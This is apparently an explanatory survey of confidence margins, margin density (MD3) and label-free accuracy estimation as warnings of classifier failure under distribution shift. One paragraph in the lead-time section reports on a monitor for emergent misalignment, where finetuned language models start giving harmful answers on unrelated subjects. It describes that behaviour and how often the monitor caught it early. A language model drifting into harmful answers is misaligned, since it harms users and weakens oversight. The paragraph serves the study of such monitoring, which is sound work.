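# Confidence margins as early warnings of model failure under distribution shift, and the repair loops they trigger

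## Margins, distribution shift and warning time

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam for emails. Engineers fit the program to examples with known answers, measure its accuracy on other examples of the same sort, and then put it into use. Its accuracy in use is uncertain because the new inputs may differ from the examples. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

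Operators often can't check a model's answers against the truth in time. A bank, for example, may learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later. The label delay is the wait between a prediction and the arrival of its label, the right answer for that input. Because of this delay, operators look for a warning sign that they can compute from the model's outputs alone. One candidate is the margin, the gap between the score for the chosen answer and the score for the runner-up. If margins shrink before answers go wrong, a monitor could trigger repairs while the model still works. How often margins shrink first depends on what has changed and how fast, and simple arithmetic can answer much of this question.

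### Scores, confidence and margins

For each input, a classifier with $K$ possible answers computes $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The model's answer is the class with the highest logit, and its confidence is the probability of that class. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the same description fits a language model, where the input is the text so far and the classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

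The observed margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. It can be computed without a label and is never negative. *MCEL* (Yayla and Kumar, 2026) uses this definition for networks that run on error-prone memory chips. The signed margin is the logit of the right answer minus the largest logit among the wrong ones. It requires a label and is negative whenever the model is wrong. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports this quantity. Both papers use the word "margin" alone, so readers have to check which definition is meant.

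Suppose a model classifying a photograph gives "cat" a logit of 3, "fox" 2 and "dog" 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%, so the model answers "cat" with 70.5% confidence. The observed margin is 3 − 2 = 1, whichever animal is in the photograph. The signed margin depends on the animal. It is 3 − 2 = +1 for a cat, 2 − 3 = −1 for a fox and 0 − 3 = −3 for a dog.

If every logit is doubled, to 6, 4 and 0, the answer is still "cat", but the observed margin rises to 2 and the confidence to 87.9%. Doubling the logits for every input would change no answers, so accuracy would stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro state the general rule that multiplying all logits by the same positive number preserves their order, and therefore the answer. Engineers use this kind of rescaling, called temperature scaling, to correct overconfident networks, a practice that goes back to *On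 Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017).

A margin of 2 in one model is therefore no sign that it is safer than another model with a margin of 1. According to *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the image network ResNet-50 may have margins ten times as wide as those of the smaller MobileNetV2 on the same photographs. Distances measured inside a network have the same defect. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes how multiplying the weights of one layer by a large constant and dividing those of the next layer by it inflates these distances without changing the classifications.

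One way around this is to measure margins in units of the model's own median margin on validation data. Wang and colleagues use this unit to scale random noise that they add to the logits. They divide the variance of the noise by the square of that median, so that a given setting disturbs different models to a comparable degree. The other way is to compare a model only with its own past. Figures in the same paper suggest that such a baseline is steady as long as the data are. The median margin of one network was 3.55 on 25,000 images it had not learned from and 3.53 on the official test images. But when engineers retrain the model or adjust its temperature, every margin may change without any loss of accuracy, and they have to set a new baseline.

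### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift can change $P(x)$, how often each kind of input occurs; $P(y)$, how often each right answer occurs; or $P(y \mid x)$, the chance that $y$ is the right answer to input $x$.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, users of a plant-identification app might switch from taking pictures in daylight to taking them at night with a flash. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a picture of a daisy is still "daisy".

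In label shift, the label distribution $P(y)$ changes but the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, a larger share of a clinic's patients have influenza in winter than in July, but the illness causes the same symptoms.

In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. Suppose a town moves yoghurt pots from the yellow bin to the grey one. Residents send the sorting app the same kinds of photographs as last month, but the right answer for some of them has changed.

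Names for the types of distribution shift vary. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, call a change in $P(x)$ alone virtual drift and a change in $P(y \mid x)$ alone real drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, notes that some authors call the first "data drift" and reserve "concept drift" for the second.

For a fixed model, the observed margin depends only on the input. Pure concept shift changes the right answers but not the distribution of inputs, so the distribution of observed margins stays the same. The sorting app, for example, keeps sending yoghurt pots to the yellow bin with the same margins as before, even if that bin is now wrong. Label shift usually changes the distribution of margins because it changes the mix of inputs, but there are exceptions. Suppose a model misses 20% of influenza cases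 and errs on 2% of other patients. When the share of influenza patients rises from 10% to 40%, the model's error rate rises from 3.8% to 9.2%. If margins have the same distribution in both groups, their overall distribution doesn't change. Under covariate shift, the effect on margins depends on where the new inputs fall. Night photographs may fall close to the boundary between two answers, where margins are small, or in a region where the model gives wrong answers with wide margins.

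Tan and colleagues therefore hold that without labels one can detect only virtual drift or a mixture of virtual and real drift. As *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains, detectors that work without labels assume that inputs and correct answers often change together, so that a change in the inputs is evidence of a change in the answers.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) states the limit as a theorem about any fixed score that a program computes from an input. If the joint distribution of the inputs does not change, no way of pooling such scores can distinguish a healthy period from a failing one better than chance. Sanderink tested this by pooling a learned estimate of the model's error over 10,000 small photographs at a time. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad batch gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good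 one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pooled score reached 0.955 when the photographs were blurred or otherwise corrupted, but exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. The second result was almost certain in advance, since relabelling pictures cannot alter a score computed from them. The experiment did not test margins, but the theorem covers them too because they are also computed from the input.

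The same paper reports a messier case, a model that ranks at most 100 US shares by expected return. The pooled score identified bad trading days with an AUROC of about 0.55, while a measure built from realised returns, which are the labels, reached 0.721. These results come from a single-author preprint that simulated trading on past data, and the ranking model failed its acceptance test on the final stretch of that data. Still, they suggest that shifts close to pure concept shift occur in real data.

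Visible shifts that do no harm are also common. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared tissue images from two outside sites with those from the site where a tumour classifier was in use, and concluded that even a large shift in the inputs need not affect the classification boundary. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, start from the same observation and call deciding without labels when to retrain an open challenge. An operator wants to catch harmful shifts, meaning those that lower performance by more than a stated tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) measures harm as the increase in the model's expected loss over its level under normal conditions.

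### Why margins might shrink before accuracy falls

Margins matter because a model's answer changes only when the second-highest score exceeds the highest. A disturbance that narrows the gap between them without closing it doesn't reduce accuracy. Yayla and Kumar apply this to flipped bits in a chip's memory, where an answer with a wider observed margin can withstand a larger disturbance. They then trained networks to have wide margins, and accuracy at a bit error rate of 1% improved by up to 15%.

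Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner measurement. To hinder customers from copying a model, they add random noise to its logits, and they recorded accuracy as the noise grew. Without noise, a small image network, ResNet-20, was right on 66.7% of images in a hundred-class test. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.70 lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, to 64.8%, and roughly doubling the noise to 1.44 lowered it by another 5.2 points, to 59.6%. Across their models, accuracy stayed near its starting level while the margin exceeded the noise, then dropped sharply. Answers with small margins changed first. At a setting that kept three quarters of the original accuracy, noise flipped 42.6% of all answers on the hundred-class test and 72.8% of those in the fifth with the smallest margins. Random noise changes every logit independently and by the same amount on average, while real shifts are less uniform.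 These curves therefore show that margins can buffer accuracy against disturbance, but not how often a natural shift erodes that buffer slowly.

A simple model reproduces the flat start and the steep drop. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes and its signed margins follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. The classifier errs when the signed margin is below zero, so its error rate is $\Phi(-\mu)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

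| Mean signed margin | Error rate | Mean observed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.02 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.17 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 1.17 |
| −3 | 99.9% | 3.00 |

When the mean margin falls from 3 to 2, accuracy drops by about two percentage points, and when it falls from 2 to 1, accuracy drops by almost fourteen. Someone watching only accuracy would hardly notice the first step, even though the mean margin has already shrunk by a third.

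Suppose the mean margin starts at 3 and falls by 0.1 a week, and the operator tolerates an error rate of up to 5%, which corresponds to a mean of 1.64. The model becomes unacceptable after thirteen and a half weeks. An alarm set at a mean of 2.5, where the error rate is still 0.6%, goes off after five weeks and gives about eight and a half weeks' warning. If the mean falls ten times as fast, the same alarm gives six days' warning.

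### What the absolute value hides

So far the example has used signed margins, which need labels. For two classes, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) uses a single logit $f(x)$, whose sign gives the predicted class, and a label $y$ that is either +1 or −1. The signed margin is $y f(x)$. An operator who wants this margin but doesn't have $y$ can compute only the absolute value $|f(x)|$.

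The last column of the table gives the average of that absolute value. Between means of 3 and 2 it follows the signed margin closely. After that it falls more slowly, dropping only from 1.17 to 0.80 while the error rate rises from 15.9% to 50%. It then rises again, and at a mean of −3 the observed margins have the same distribution as at +3, although nearly every answer is wrong. This can happen overnight if a software update swaps the codes for the two classes, so that every "yes" in the records now means "no". The same ambiguity affects margin density, the share of inputs close to the boundary, which *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposed as a drift signal. The ambiguity is a special case of a general theorem on how little can be learned about accuracy from unlabelled data alone.

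A full reversal is rare, but a partial one can still cause many errors. If 95% of inputs keep a mean signed margin of 3 and the other 5%, say the customers of one newly acquired branch, move to a mean of −3, the error rate rises from 0.1% to 5.1% while the distribution of observed margins stays the same.

### Tracking, predicting and leaving time

Papers and product descriptions often use "early warning" for three claims without distinguishing them. The weakest is that margins track current accuracy, so that accuracy is low when margins are low. A stronger claim is that margins predict later accuracy, so that an operator can learn something about next month from a fall in margins today that they couldn't learn from today's accuracy. The third, and the one that matters for repair, is that the warning comes long enough before the failure for the operator to act. A monitor can track accuracy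 almost perfectly and still give no warning, because margins and accuracy fall at the same time.

Lead time makes the difference measurable. It is the time between a warning and the moment accuracy falls below its acceptable level:

$$L = t_{\text{failure}} - t_{\text{warning}}$$

A positive value means that the warning came first. (Some authors subtract the other way round, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) among them, so that early alarms get negative numbers.)

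*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) shows that a monitor can detect failure with few false alarms and still give little advance warning. The paper's monitor, which does not use margins, checks language models during further training for emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model with narrow extra training to start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A run counted as a failure once the rate of such answers reached 6%. The monitor's false-positive rate was only 2.0%, but its median lead was zero in the 24 training runs that had both an alarm and a failure. Of those alarms, 4 came before the failure, 16 came at the same checkpoint and 4 came after.

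Positive leads also need checking, because an alarm that goes off at random will sometimes precede a failure. If an alarm has a 1% chance of sounding each day and the model fails on day 100, the chance of at least one earlier alarm is 63%, and that alarm may come months before the failure. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* therefore scores every monitor against random alarms with the same overall alarm budget. It also counts alarms in the 256 tokens before a language model's output starts to fail separately from earlier ones.

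The same problem appears in research on hardware failure. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), on predicting faults in graphics processors, reports median leads of 17 to 36 hours for its own system. A rival system gave longer leads for one type of fault, but only 18% of its alarms were correct. On another type, the rival caught every fault but raised 121 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in twenty was correct. Operators soon ignore alarms like that, so the paper counts an earlier warning as better only at a comparable precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The median leads also cover only the faults that the system caught. Leaving out missed faults makes any average lead look better than what an operator can count on.

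Measured warning time also depends on the rule for counting a failure as caught. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) treats a failure as missed if the alarm drops out at any point in the interval before it. Suppose a margin monitor raises an alarm in March, the alarm stops in April, and the model fails in May. A lenient rule that counts from the first alarm would credit the monitor with two months of warning, but the paper's rule would credit it with none.

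### Abrupt shocks and the repair loop

Each of these early warnings depends on a period when something has changed but accuracy has not yet dropped. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) looks for such a period in models that work on networks of linked items. Its signal is a change in which links the model relies on. This change comes before the drop in accuracy only if the model has a fallback, meaning other links that can support the prediction for a while. In the normal-distribution example, the fallback is the width of the margin.

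An abrupt shift may leave no such period. If the mean margin drops from 3 to 1 between Monday and Tuesday, small margins and an error rate of 15.9% both first appear in Tuesday's predictions, so no threshold produces a warning on Monday. This happens in a shock, an abrupt shift of a kind that the designers neither trained for nor tested. Tan and colleagues' example of abrupt drift is the sudden movement of share prices in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* includes a sudden knockout among its tests as a negative control, because a true early-warning signal should show no lead there. A monitor that seems to do well on that test is only detecting the change quickly.

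Fast detection is still useful when labels arrive late. If labels take three months and margins collapse on the day of the shock, an alarm the next morning comes almost three months before the labels. This only works if the shock moves margins, and detection still takes some data. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera and added noise to the images. Their monitor, which compares new data with old and does not use margins, raised the alarm an average of about 15 iterations after the degradation began, compared with 38 for an older method.

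An alarm is one part of a repair loop, the repeated cycle of monitoring a deployed model, diagnosing what has changed, changing the model or its surroundings, and testing the result. The trigger is the rule that turns a monitored quantity into a decision to inspect or repair. Diagnosis matters because the same drop in performance can call for different remedies. In the aircraft example of Hindy and colleagues, a worn camera changes the images but not the aircraft's path along the runway. The remedy is a new camera, and retraining on images from the worn one would waste effort. An unfamiliar airport changes both the images and the path, and the remedy is to collect images there and retrain. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, similarly distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data,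 and they estimate in advance how much accuracy repairing the faults would recover. Diagnosis, repair and testing all take time, so a warning prevents the failure only if its lead time is longer than their total.

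## Margin density as a trigger for retraining

The surest way to notice that a classifier has started to fail is to check its answers against labels, but labels cost money. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), Sethi and Kantardzic consider a program that looks for hate speech among 500 million tweets a day. They estimate that labelling 0.5% of those tweets would cost $50,000 a day and require 350 people. Their algorithm, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), therefore requests labels only after the classifier's margins have changed. It is an early example of a complete repair loop, from a margin-based alarm to a retrained model.

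### The loop step by step

Margin density is the share of inputs that fall close to the boundary between two answers. How to measure "close" depends on the classifier. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary and tries to leave a wide gap on either side of it. It gives each input $x$ a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ and $b$ come from training, and the sign of the score is the answer. Inputs with scores between −1 and 1 lie inside the gap. MD3 marks them with a signal $S$ and averages the signal over $n$ inputs:

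$$S(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |w \cdot x + b| \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad MD = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i)$$

Since $|w \cdot x + b|$ is the observed margin of a two-class model, $MD$ is the share of inputs whose observed margin is at most 1.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have no such distance. Sethi and Kantardzic instead train 20 trees, each on a random half of the features (the measured properties of an input), and average the trees' predicted probabilities. An input is inside the margin if the two classes' average probabilities differ by 0.5 or less, meaning the more likely class has a probability of at most 0.75.

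MD3 also needs to know what is normal. It splits the labelled training data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. The results give a reference margin density $MD_{ref}$ and a reference accuracy $Acc_{ref}$, with standard deviations $\sigma_{ref}$ and $\sigma_{acc}$. Once the model is in use, MD3 updates a moving average after each input:

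$$MD_t = \lambda\, MD_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, S(x_t), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

A larger $N$ makes the average slower to change. The algorithm raises an alarm when

$$|MD_t - MD_{ref}| > \theta\, \sigma_{ref}$$

and then requests labels for the next $N$ inputs. It retrains the model on them only if accuracy has fallen by a similar standard:

$$Acc_{ref} - Acc_{new} > \theta\, \sigma_{acc}$$

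Otherwise it discards the labels and keeps the model. Sethi and Kantardzic set $\theta$ to 2 in their experiments.

Suppose an SVM has a reference margin density of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and $N$ is 10. With $\theta = 2$, an average above 0.20 sets off the alarm.

| Input | Score | Inside the margin? | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.100 |
| 1 | 2.3 | No | 0.090 |
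| 2 | −0.4 | Yes | 0.181 |
| 3 | 1.8 | No | 0.163 |
| 4 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.247 |

The alarm goes off at the fourth input, and MD3 requests labels for the next ten. If the reference accuracy is 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points, accuracy has to be below 85% to justify retraining. MD3 would therefore retrain the model if it got eight or fewer of the ten right, and would treat nine or ten as a false alarm.

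Two borderline inputs out of four are poor evidence, so the experiments used values of $N$ from 150 to 2,500. At $N = 500$, a single input moves the average by at most 0.002, which makes the alarm steadier but slower. Suppose the true share of inputs inside the margin jumps from 10% to 30% and the alarm threshold is still 20%. The average takes about 350 inputs to reach the threshold, and the labels come from the next 500 inputs. The old model therefore handles roughly 850 inputs after the shift before a replacement is ready, even if every label arrives immediately.

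### Earlier monitors

Others had already used a classifier's scores to detect drift. Dries and Rückert (2009) applied standard statistical tests to a classifier's outputs and tracked an SVM's average uncertainty. Dredze, Oates and Piatko (2010), in *We're Not in Kansas Anymore*, looked for changes of domain in text, also without labels. Their monitor compares the distribution of recent SVM margins with an earlier one. UMBC ebiquity's *Detecting Domain Shift*, a talk announcement for this work, gives the example of a classifier trained on film reviews that begins to receive book reviews.

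Lindstrom, Mac Namee and Delany (2013) describe a monitor that triggers retraining in *Drift Detection using Uncertainty Distribution Divergence*. It divides a stream of documents into batches of 100, makes a histogram of the SVM's scores in each batch, and measures how far each histogram differs from that of a reference batch. In one version, an alarm requires this difference to exceed a threshold in two of the last three batches. The threshold is one standard deviation above the mean difference in five early batches. After an alarm, the system requests labels and builds a new model. The paper credits Lanquillon with a complete loop as early as 1999, which counted how many answers fell in a range of confident scores.

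On one person's email, accuracy averaged over spam and legitimate messages was 72.1% without updates, 87.8% with this trigger, and 94.5% with continuous retraining on recent, fully labelled email. The trigger used labels for only 42% of messages. On another person's email, the three accuracies were 80.9%, 93.2% and 97.4%, and the trigger used 24% of the labels. On an unbalanced stream of newsgroup posts, the threshold was too high for the monitor to detect the change, and accuracy was 71.7%, below the 73.5% of a model that was never updated.

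Much of the gap to continuous retraining came from how long the repair took. Lindstrom and colleagues rebuilt the model from equal numbers of examples of each class, and in the first email stream only about one message in twelve belonged to the smaller class. Collecting 150 examples of that class takes around 1,800 messages on average, and the outdated model still sorts all of them.

### Which changes move margin density

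These earlier monitors respond to changes anywhere in the distribution of scores. MD3 counts only inputs near the boundary, on the reasoning that changes elsewhere seldom cause errors. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on artificial data, mostly with two features. They trained a model on 500 points and tested it on 500 more from a changed distribution. For comparison they computed the Hellinger distance, which measures how far the histograms of the features have moved and ignores the classifier. On their scale it runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms that don't overlap. The results for the SVM were:

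| Test | Change in the data | Change in error rate | Change in margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0-A1 | One feature shifts across the boundary | +0.19 | +0.43 | 0.33 |
| A0-A2 | Shift away from the boundary | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| A0-A3 | Equal shift towards the boundary | +0.05 | +0.42 | 0.58 |
| A0-A4 | All features shift at once | +0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| B0-B1 | An irrelevant third feature shifts | 0 | +0.02 | 0.27 |
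| C0-C1 | Tightly packed classes shift | +0.41 | −0.72 | 0.82 |

In A0-A3, margin density rises by 0.42 while the error rate rises by only 0.05, so an alert at this point would reach the operator early, when the model still mostly works. But in A0-A1, margin density rises by almost the same amount and the error rate rises nearly four times as much. The size of the rise in margin density is therefore a poor guide to how much time is left. The comparison with the Hellinger distance still favours MD3, because that distance is the same for the harmless shift in A0-A2 and the harmful one in A0-A3.

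In A0-A4 the model starts to get half of its answers wrong, but the alarm doesn't go off. Margin density falls by 0.05, compared with 0.04 in the harmless A0-A2. With the ensemble of trees, margin density doesn't change in either test, even though the error rate rises by 0.50 in A0-A4. The inputs have moved well past the decision boundary, where margins computed without labels look as wide as before.

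In C0-C1, many inputs lie inside the margin at first, and the shift moves most of them out of it, often to the wrong side. A monitor that triggered only when margins shrank would register this as an improvement. MD3 detects the shift because its rule uses the absolute change, but an operator needs labels to tell whether the model has become better or worse.

MD3 can detect a shift that affects some features but miss one that affects them all. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a good classifier as a committee whose members judge the same input from different features. If only some features shift, the members disagree, and more inputs land inside the margin. If all the features shift together, the members can agree on the wrong answer. The same reasoning explains a failure they found with a type of logistic regression, another linear classifier, that relies on as few features as possible. With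 this classifier, MD3 raised no alarm on a stream of phishing websites, and accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without any updates.

They respond to A0-A4 by arguing that such drastic changes, affecting all features at once, are rare in practice and better handled by novelty detectors, which look for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The point about novelty detectors is reasonable, since the Hellinger distance was also high in that test, but they give no figures to show that such changes are rare. A new camera or a change of measuring units could alter most features overnight, and a shock may well be of this kind. MD3 is therefore safer as one monitor among several than as the only one.

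A further test shows a drawback of ignoring small changes. The data had 20 features, the first five of them irrelevant to the answer, and the researchers shifted more and more of them. The average uncertainty of an ensemble of trees, a signal like the one Dries and Rückert had tracked, began to change when the shift reached the sixth feature. Margin density first changed at the eleventh, and the error rate jumped from 0 to 0.50 at the twelfth. Sethi and Kantardzic count this in favour of margin density, because it ignored changes that caused no errors. Average uncertainty looks better for an operator who wants time to prepare. If the features had shifted one a week, it would have given six weeks' notice, and margin density would have given one. But the test varied the size of the shift, not its timing, and a signal that responds to every harmless change will also produce more false alarms.

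### Accuracy, labels and false alarms

Sethi and Kantardzic then ran the whole loop on longer streams. They compared MD3 with a static model, a detector that used every label to track accuracy, and a detector based on the Hellinger distance. The two methods that detected drift without labels followed the same procedure after an alarm, so a false alarm used up a batch of labels.

The researchers made six streams by introducing drift into ordinary data sets. Halfway through each stream, they shuffled the values of the most informative quarter of the features for one class. On data about a bank's customers, for example, this reduced a fixed model's accuracy from 83.2% to 56.2%. Both versions of MD3 detected the change in all six streams, with one false alarm each. Accuracy over the whole stream averaged about 77% without updates, 92.8% with full labels and 91.8% with either version of MD3.

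The Hellinger detector averaged 91.9%, so its six false alarms wasted labels but did not lower accuracy. When the researchers instead shuffled the least informative quarter of the features, which did little harm, the Hellinger detector raised twelve alarms across the six streams and MD3 raised none.

These streams also count against the simple idea that margins shrink when a model begins to fail. After the change, the SVM's margin density rose in three streams and fell in the other three, while the tree ensemble's rose in all six.

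Four more streams came from computer security, where attackers keep changing their methods and nobody knows exactly when the drifts occurred. False alarms are especially risky here because an attacker who can provoke them can use up the defender's labeling budget.

| Stream | No updates | All labels | MD3, SVM | MD3, ensemble | Hellinger | Labels used by MD3 | Labels used by Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
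| Spam | 57.5% | 90.6% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 12.6% | 21.9% |
| Phishing | 86.9% | 92.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 5.3% | 21.3% |
| Network intrusion | 79.6% | 90.1% | 89.4% | 89.9% | 87.2% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

On average, MD3 used 88.8% fewer labels than the fully labelled detector and came within about a point of its accuracy. Two of MD3's six alarms were false, compared with seven of twelve for the Hellinger detector. MD3 raised only one alarm on the phishing stream, where the fully labelled detector found two drifts. The label percentages exclude the first 15% of each stream, which every method used as labelled training data.

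A fully labelled detector needs many labels, but an operator could also use as many labels as MD3 does to check random emails. MD3 used 1,000 labels on the spam stream, enough to check roughly one email in five. If accuracy dropped from 90% to 50%, thirty random checks would find about fifteen errors instead of three, and at that rate they would take only about 150 emails. The operator would then need more labels for retraining, but the detection would not depend on margins and would also work for concept shift. The experiments don't include this comparison, so they show that MD3 uses fewer labels than constant checking, but not that it beats occasional checking.

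The results were closer on two common benchmark streams. For Australian electricity prices, accuracy was 62.3% without updates, 68.4% with full labels, 66.9% and 67.7% with the two versions of MD3, and 66.4% with the Hellinger detector. MD3 used 13% of the labels, and the Hellinger detector used 26%. For forest types, the ensemble version of MD3 reached 75.4%, slightly above the fully labelled detector's 74.2%, while the SVM version reached 71.3%. The two versions used 29.6% and 24.2% of the labels, compared with 33.6% for the Hellinger detector.

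The exact width of the margin mattered little within a broad range. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend a cutoff between 0.25 and 0.75 for the difference in the ensemble's probabilities. With a cutoff of 0.05, too few phishing websites fell inside the margin for the monitor to detect the drift.

### Lead time

None of these experiments measured lead time. In the six streams with an introduced drift, the change is abrupt, so there is no slow decline for an alarm to precede. Sethi and Kantardzic report that MD3's alarms came close to those of the fully labelled detector, though the ensemble version was delayed on two streams. These results are evidence that MD3 can detect drift quickly without labels, but they do not show that it warns of a failure in advance.

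The second step of the loop even works against early warnings. If margin density changes while accuracy is still good, the labeled data show no significant drop in accuracy, so MD3 records a false alarm and does not retrain the model. Something like this may have happened on the spam stream. The two versions raised alarms at emails 3,829 and 3,676, where accuracy had dipped slightly but not enough to justify retraining, and the results count both as false. This count does not consider what would have happened to accuracy next without intervention, so it cannot distinguish early alarms from wrong ones.

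An early alarm may still lead to retraining. Under the rule Sethi and Kantardzic describe, the alarm can fire again while margin density remains outside its normal range, so a later batch of labels may confirm a drop in accuracy. But the operator pays for each batch and gets a new model only after accuracy has fallen. To prevent failure, the operator would have to respond differently to the early alarm, such as by keeping the first batch of labels and preparing a replacement model before the old one becomes unacceptable.

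The loop also assumes that someone can provide labels on request. A person can label an email as spam or not by reading it, but labels for fraudulent payments take a long time to arrive, and MD3 can neither confirm the drop nor retrain until they do.

The evidence from the earlier system of Lindstrom and colleagues is no clearer. On a stream of news articles, their signal began to rise before the planned change in the topic of interest. Accuracy dropped in the same stretch, and they attribute both to a natural drift in the news, so the signal appears to have tracked a decline already under way.

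### Later detectors and benchmarks

Later work applied the idea to neural networks. *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (2021) estimates uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through a network several times with different units switched off and compares the outputs. A second algorithm triggers retraining when it detects a change in the average uncertainty. The paper reports better results than competing methods on two synthetic and ten real data sets, covering classification and numerical prediction. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) instead divides past predictions into an older and a newer sample and compares their uncertainty histograms with a chi-square test. The "early" in its title refers to detecting drift, not to lead time.

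Software for practitioners includes similar monitors. Cloudera Fast Forward's *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* lists a test for changes in margin density among its methods. The detector in DataEval's *Drift Uncertainty* compares a model's uncertainty on new data with its uncertainty on a reference set. Its documentation advises against taking the reference set from the training data, because a model may be more confident about examples it has already seen. An operator who did so could mistake ordinary uncertainty on new inputs for drift. MD3 avoids this problem by measuring its reference margin density on the part of the training data held out in each round of cross-validation.

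Comparing such detectors fairly is difficult because the timing of drift in real streams is usually unknown, while artificial streams have known drifts but may not resemble real data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) therefore adds controlled changes to seven real streams, much as Sethi and Kantardzic did with their six data sets. It simulates changes in how common the classes are, swapped class labels, permuted features and filtered features, each in an abrupt and a gradual form. The gradual forms matter most for early warning because they leave time for a signal to change before accuracy has finished falling. Swapped labels are a useful control because a monitor that uses only unlabelled margins should do no better than chance on them.

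Where labels are available, error rates can also provide warnings. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reviews 15 detectors and tests them under gradual and sudden drift, including a family based on factory quality control methods. A well-known member of that family, the Drift Detection Method of 2004, uses the lowest error rate seen so far, plus its standard deviation, as a baseline. It issues a warning when the error rate rises roughly two standard deviations above the lowest rate, and signals drift when the rise reaches three. A margin monitor would give an operator with prompt labels extra time only if it raised an alarm before that first warning.

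## Estimating accuracy from confidence without labels

A change in margin density shows that the inputs have changed, but not how many of the model's answers are wrong. MD3 has to request labels to find that out. Later methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence on unlabelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one of the simplest, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC).

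### Three estimates from the same numbers

ATC needs a trained classifier, labelled validation examples that the classifier was not trained on, and a batch of new inputs without labels. It first sets a threshold $t$ so that the share of validation examples with confidence below $t$ equals the classifier's error rate on those examples. It then estimates accuracy on the new inputs as the share of them with confidence above $t$.

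Suppose a model has given the following confidences on ten validation cases and ten deployment cases:

| Validation confidence | Answer right? | Deployment confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | Yes | 0.95 |
| 0.96 | Yes | 0.91 |
| 0.94 | Yes | 0.86 |
| 0.91 | No | 0.81 |
| 0.88 | Yes | 0.78 |
| 0.83 | Yes | 0.65 |
| 0.77 | Yes | 0.61 |
| 0.66 | No | 0.55 |
| 0.58 | Yes | 0.50 |

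The model is wrong on two of the ten validation cases, so ATC sets the threshold so that two of the ten cases lie below it. Any value between 0.66 and 0.77 works, such as 0.70. Six of the deployment cases lie above 0.70, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%.

A simpler estimate is the average confidence, which is 76% on the deployment cases. This estimate is correct only if the model is calibrated on the new data, so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The example model is already overconfident on the validation data, where its average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 80%.

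Difference of confidences, a method that Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects for this. It subtracts the fall in average confidence from the validation accuracy:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{validation accuracy} - (\text{validation confidence} - \text{new confidence})$$

Here the result is 80% − (85% − 76%) = 71%. The method assumes that the model is as overconfident on the new data as on the old. The three estimates are 60%, 76% and 71%, and determining which is closest would require labels for the deployment cases.

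Ten cases are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real estimate. Garg and colleagues prove that, when there is no shift, ATC's error is at most about 3 percentage points with 95% probability, given 10,000 validation examples. With ten examples, the same formula gives a bound of 94 points, which is too loose to be useful.

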